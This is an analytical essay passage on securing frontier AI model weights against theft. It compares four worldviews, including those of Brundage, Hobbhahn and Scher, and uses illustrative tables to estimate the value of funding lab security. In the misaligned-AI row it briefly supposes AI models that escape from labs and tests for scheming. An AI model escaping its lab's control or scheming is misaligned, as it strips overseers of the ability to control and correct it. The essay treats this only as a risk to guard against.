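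The AI Futures Project proposes a way to protect weights without trusting the labs. In July 2026 its leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, said that AI companies should be transparent about "everything but the model weights", according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The project's *AI 2040 transparency plan* would put frontier research in data centres that American and Chinese officials monitor. Anyone could buy computing time there and run experiments on the latest models. The weights would be stored in a database that no one, not even the lab's own researchers, could view.

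The plan would limit outgoing data to about 1 megabyte per second. At that rate, copying the hypothetical two-terabyte model from earlier would take about 23 days, compared with 231 under the cap in the SL5 example. The plan would also copy all outgoing data to a public database, so a thief would have to hide the weights in data that anyone could inspect.

This openness makes theft more likely, and the project accepts that. In *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* its co-author estimates how much of AI progress would leak to secret projects under three arrangements:

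| Arrangement | Training methods and data that leak | Weights that stay safe | Total progress that leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly all research is public | 67% | 90% | 38% |
| Auditors publish redacted reports | 47% | 99% | 24% |
| Researchers and auditors stay sealed inside | 14% | 99.9% | 7% |

The post labels the first column as the share defended, but its totals add up only if the column shows the share that leaks, as in the transparency plan. The totals give methods and weights equal importance. With public research, raising the safe share of the weights from 90% to 99% would cut the total leak by only 4.5 percentage points, because most of the leak comes from the methods. The project recommends public research anyway because it considers poor regulation a bigger danger than secret projects. It admits that its members aren't security experts.

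Distrust of governments leads to a different worry, that officials will use security arguments to restrict the public's access to AI. In *Locked Down*, which discusses the dispute over Anthropic's Fable model, Leicht argues that security officials' objections to open models are only the easiest ones to make. "It won't stop there," he writes. Someone who shares his concern may support guarding weights but avoid arguing for it in language that officials could use for this purpose.

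### Whether SL3 has value on its own

Suppose, for illustration, that 20 groups want a lab's weights and SL3 would stop 17 of them. If each group is equally likely to cause a disaster, SL3 removes 85% of the risk. But if the only dangerous group is one of the other three, such as a rival state, SL3 removes none of it.

Hobbhahn's view is close to the second case, because he sets SL4 as the minimum. Nevo aims for SL5 but also expects the programme to protect AI from the "overwhelming majority" of attackers, so he sees value in it even if it never stops the strongest states. Even Jordan, who fears that security encourages racing, made an exception for misuse.

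Lab security looks more promising to someone who believes partial security is worthwhile, since RAND's plan for reaching SL3 takes only six to twelve months. Donations aren't necessarily more useful in that case, because companies have good commercial reasons to pay for most of SL3 themselves.

### Four worldviews

These beliefs tend to occur in groups, though few people hold exactly the same set. Brundage fears proliferation and misuse, and doesn't want systems that outperform nearly every human programmer "stolen and abused" by whoever is good at hacking or espionage. Hobbhahn fears that misaligned AI will arrive soon. Without secure weights, he wrote, most other alignment work would be "drastically less impactful", because nobody could guarantee that whoever ran the model was using that work. An older essay, *A playbook for AI risk reduction focused on misaligned AI*, listed information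 security as one of four main ways to help, alongside alignment research, standards and monitoring, and careful AI projects. It described information security as getting little emphasis.

Scher wants a global treaty, because superintelligence "developed anywhere on Earth" would be "a threat to people everywhere". On this view, theft of a frontier model matters mainly because it would help someone continue development in secret. The AI Futures Project prefers a slowdown to a complete halt, but its *AI 2040 transparency plan* calls for weights to be kept safe from states under every option, even a ban on large-scale AI research, because a leak would "greatly accelerate covert projects". *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* reports an estimate by one of the project's writers that an international slowdown has about a 50% chance of breaking down or seriously weakening within ten years.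 After a breakdown, a country with a stolen model would start the new race from a better position.

In *Total research transparency would be nice*, a METR employee worries about concentrated power, writing that if AI progress becomes steep enough, "a small initial lead can very quickly blow up into an overwhelming advantage." Kokotajlo shares this fear, which is one reason his project advocates making the research public.

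Brundage and Hobbhahn say outright how much priority security deserves. The rankings in the last two rows of this table are inferred from what the writers ask for.

| Worldview | Place of lab security | Main reason | Evidence that would change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proliferation and misuse (Brundage) | First | Nobody can monitor or recall a stolen model | Free models that match the best closed ones, or defenders who cope well with attackers using them, would lower it |
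| Misaligned AI soon (Hobbhahn, Redwood Research) | Among the top two or three, with work on controlling AI and using it for safety research | A thief, or an escaped model, would not keep the lab's safeguards | Signs that SL4 will come too late would lower it; a reliable test for scheming would raise it |
| Halt or treaty (Scher) | Below the treaty, as a support for it | Stolen weights help secret projects, but guarded weights don't stop open racing | Discovery of a secret project using stolen weights would raise it |
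| Concentrated power (METR employee, Kokotajlo) | High for the weights, low for research secrets | Outsiders need to see the research, and a secure lead can turn into dominance | Labs that become more secure and more open at once would raise it; labs that use security to avoid scrutiny would lower it |

### The same three factors for each worldview

The value of an extra security project can be estimated as

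value = harm at stake × share that the project averts × share that would not happen anyway

In this example, 100 represents all the harm someone expects from AI. "Harm at stake" is the part that one kind of security could affect, and each worldview would fund a different kind. All inputs below are assumptions chosen to show how the factors work.

| Worldview and the security it would fund | Harm at stake | Share averted | Share that would not happen anyway | Value |
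|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse: keeping out criminals and terrorists | 60 | 10% | 20% | 1.2 |
| Misaligned AI soon: stopping states and escaping models | 40 | 10% | 70% | 2.8 |
| Halt or treaty: keeping weights from secret projects | 20 | 15% | 50% | 1.5 |
| Concentrated power: controls on who can change the weights | 30 | 5% | 90% | 1.35 |

The last factor is low in the misuse row because companies already pay for much of their protection against criminals. In the treaty row, the governments that signed would probably pay for part of the work. The last factor is highest for controls on changing the weights, since a company's leaders have little reason to restrict themselves. But these controls avert the least, because some of them would also make a dominant lab harder to challenge.

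The misuse row has the most harm at stake and the lowest value. If the last factor were 50% in every row, the values would be 3, 2, 1.5 and 0.75, and misuse would come first. Raising the harm alone could not put misuse first, because reaching 2.8 with the other inputs unchanged would take 140 points of harm, which is more than the whole scale. So a donor who mainly fears criminals should spend less time on how harmful a theft would be and more on whether the lab would have bought the protection anyway.

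Most people who share Brundage's fear worry about more than criminals. He names Russian and Chinese hackers, and companies have much weaker reasons to stop them than to stop criminals. If that makes the last factor for misuse 70%, the value rises to 4.2, the highest of the four. Fear of misuse can therefore produce either the strongest or the weakest case for donating to lab security, depending on who the likely thief is.

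These values matter only in comparison with what else the money could do. If the best rival project were worth 2 on each person's own scale, only the person who fears misaligned AI soon, and possibly the one who fears misuse by states, would fund security first.

That choice could reverse if SL4 arrived too late for the first models that automate AI research. The project might then avert 3% of the harm instead of 10%, and its value to someone with Hobbhahn's worries would fall from 2.8 to 0.84, below the other three. The share averted could even be negative if security caused more harm, by making labs race harder or helping one lab dominate, than it prevented by reducing theft. In that case, the project would be worse the more harm was at stake.
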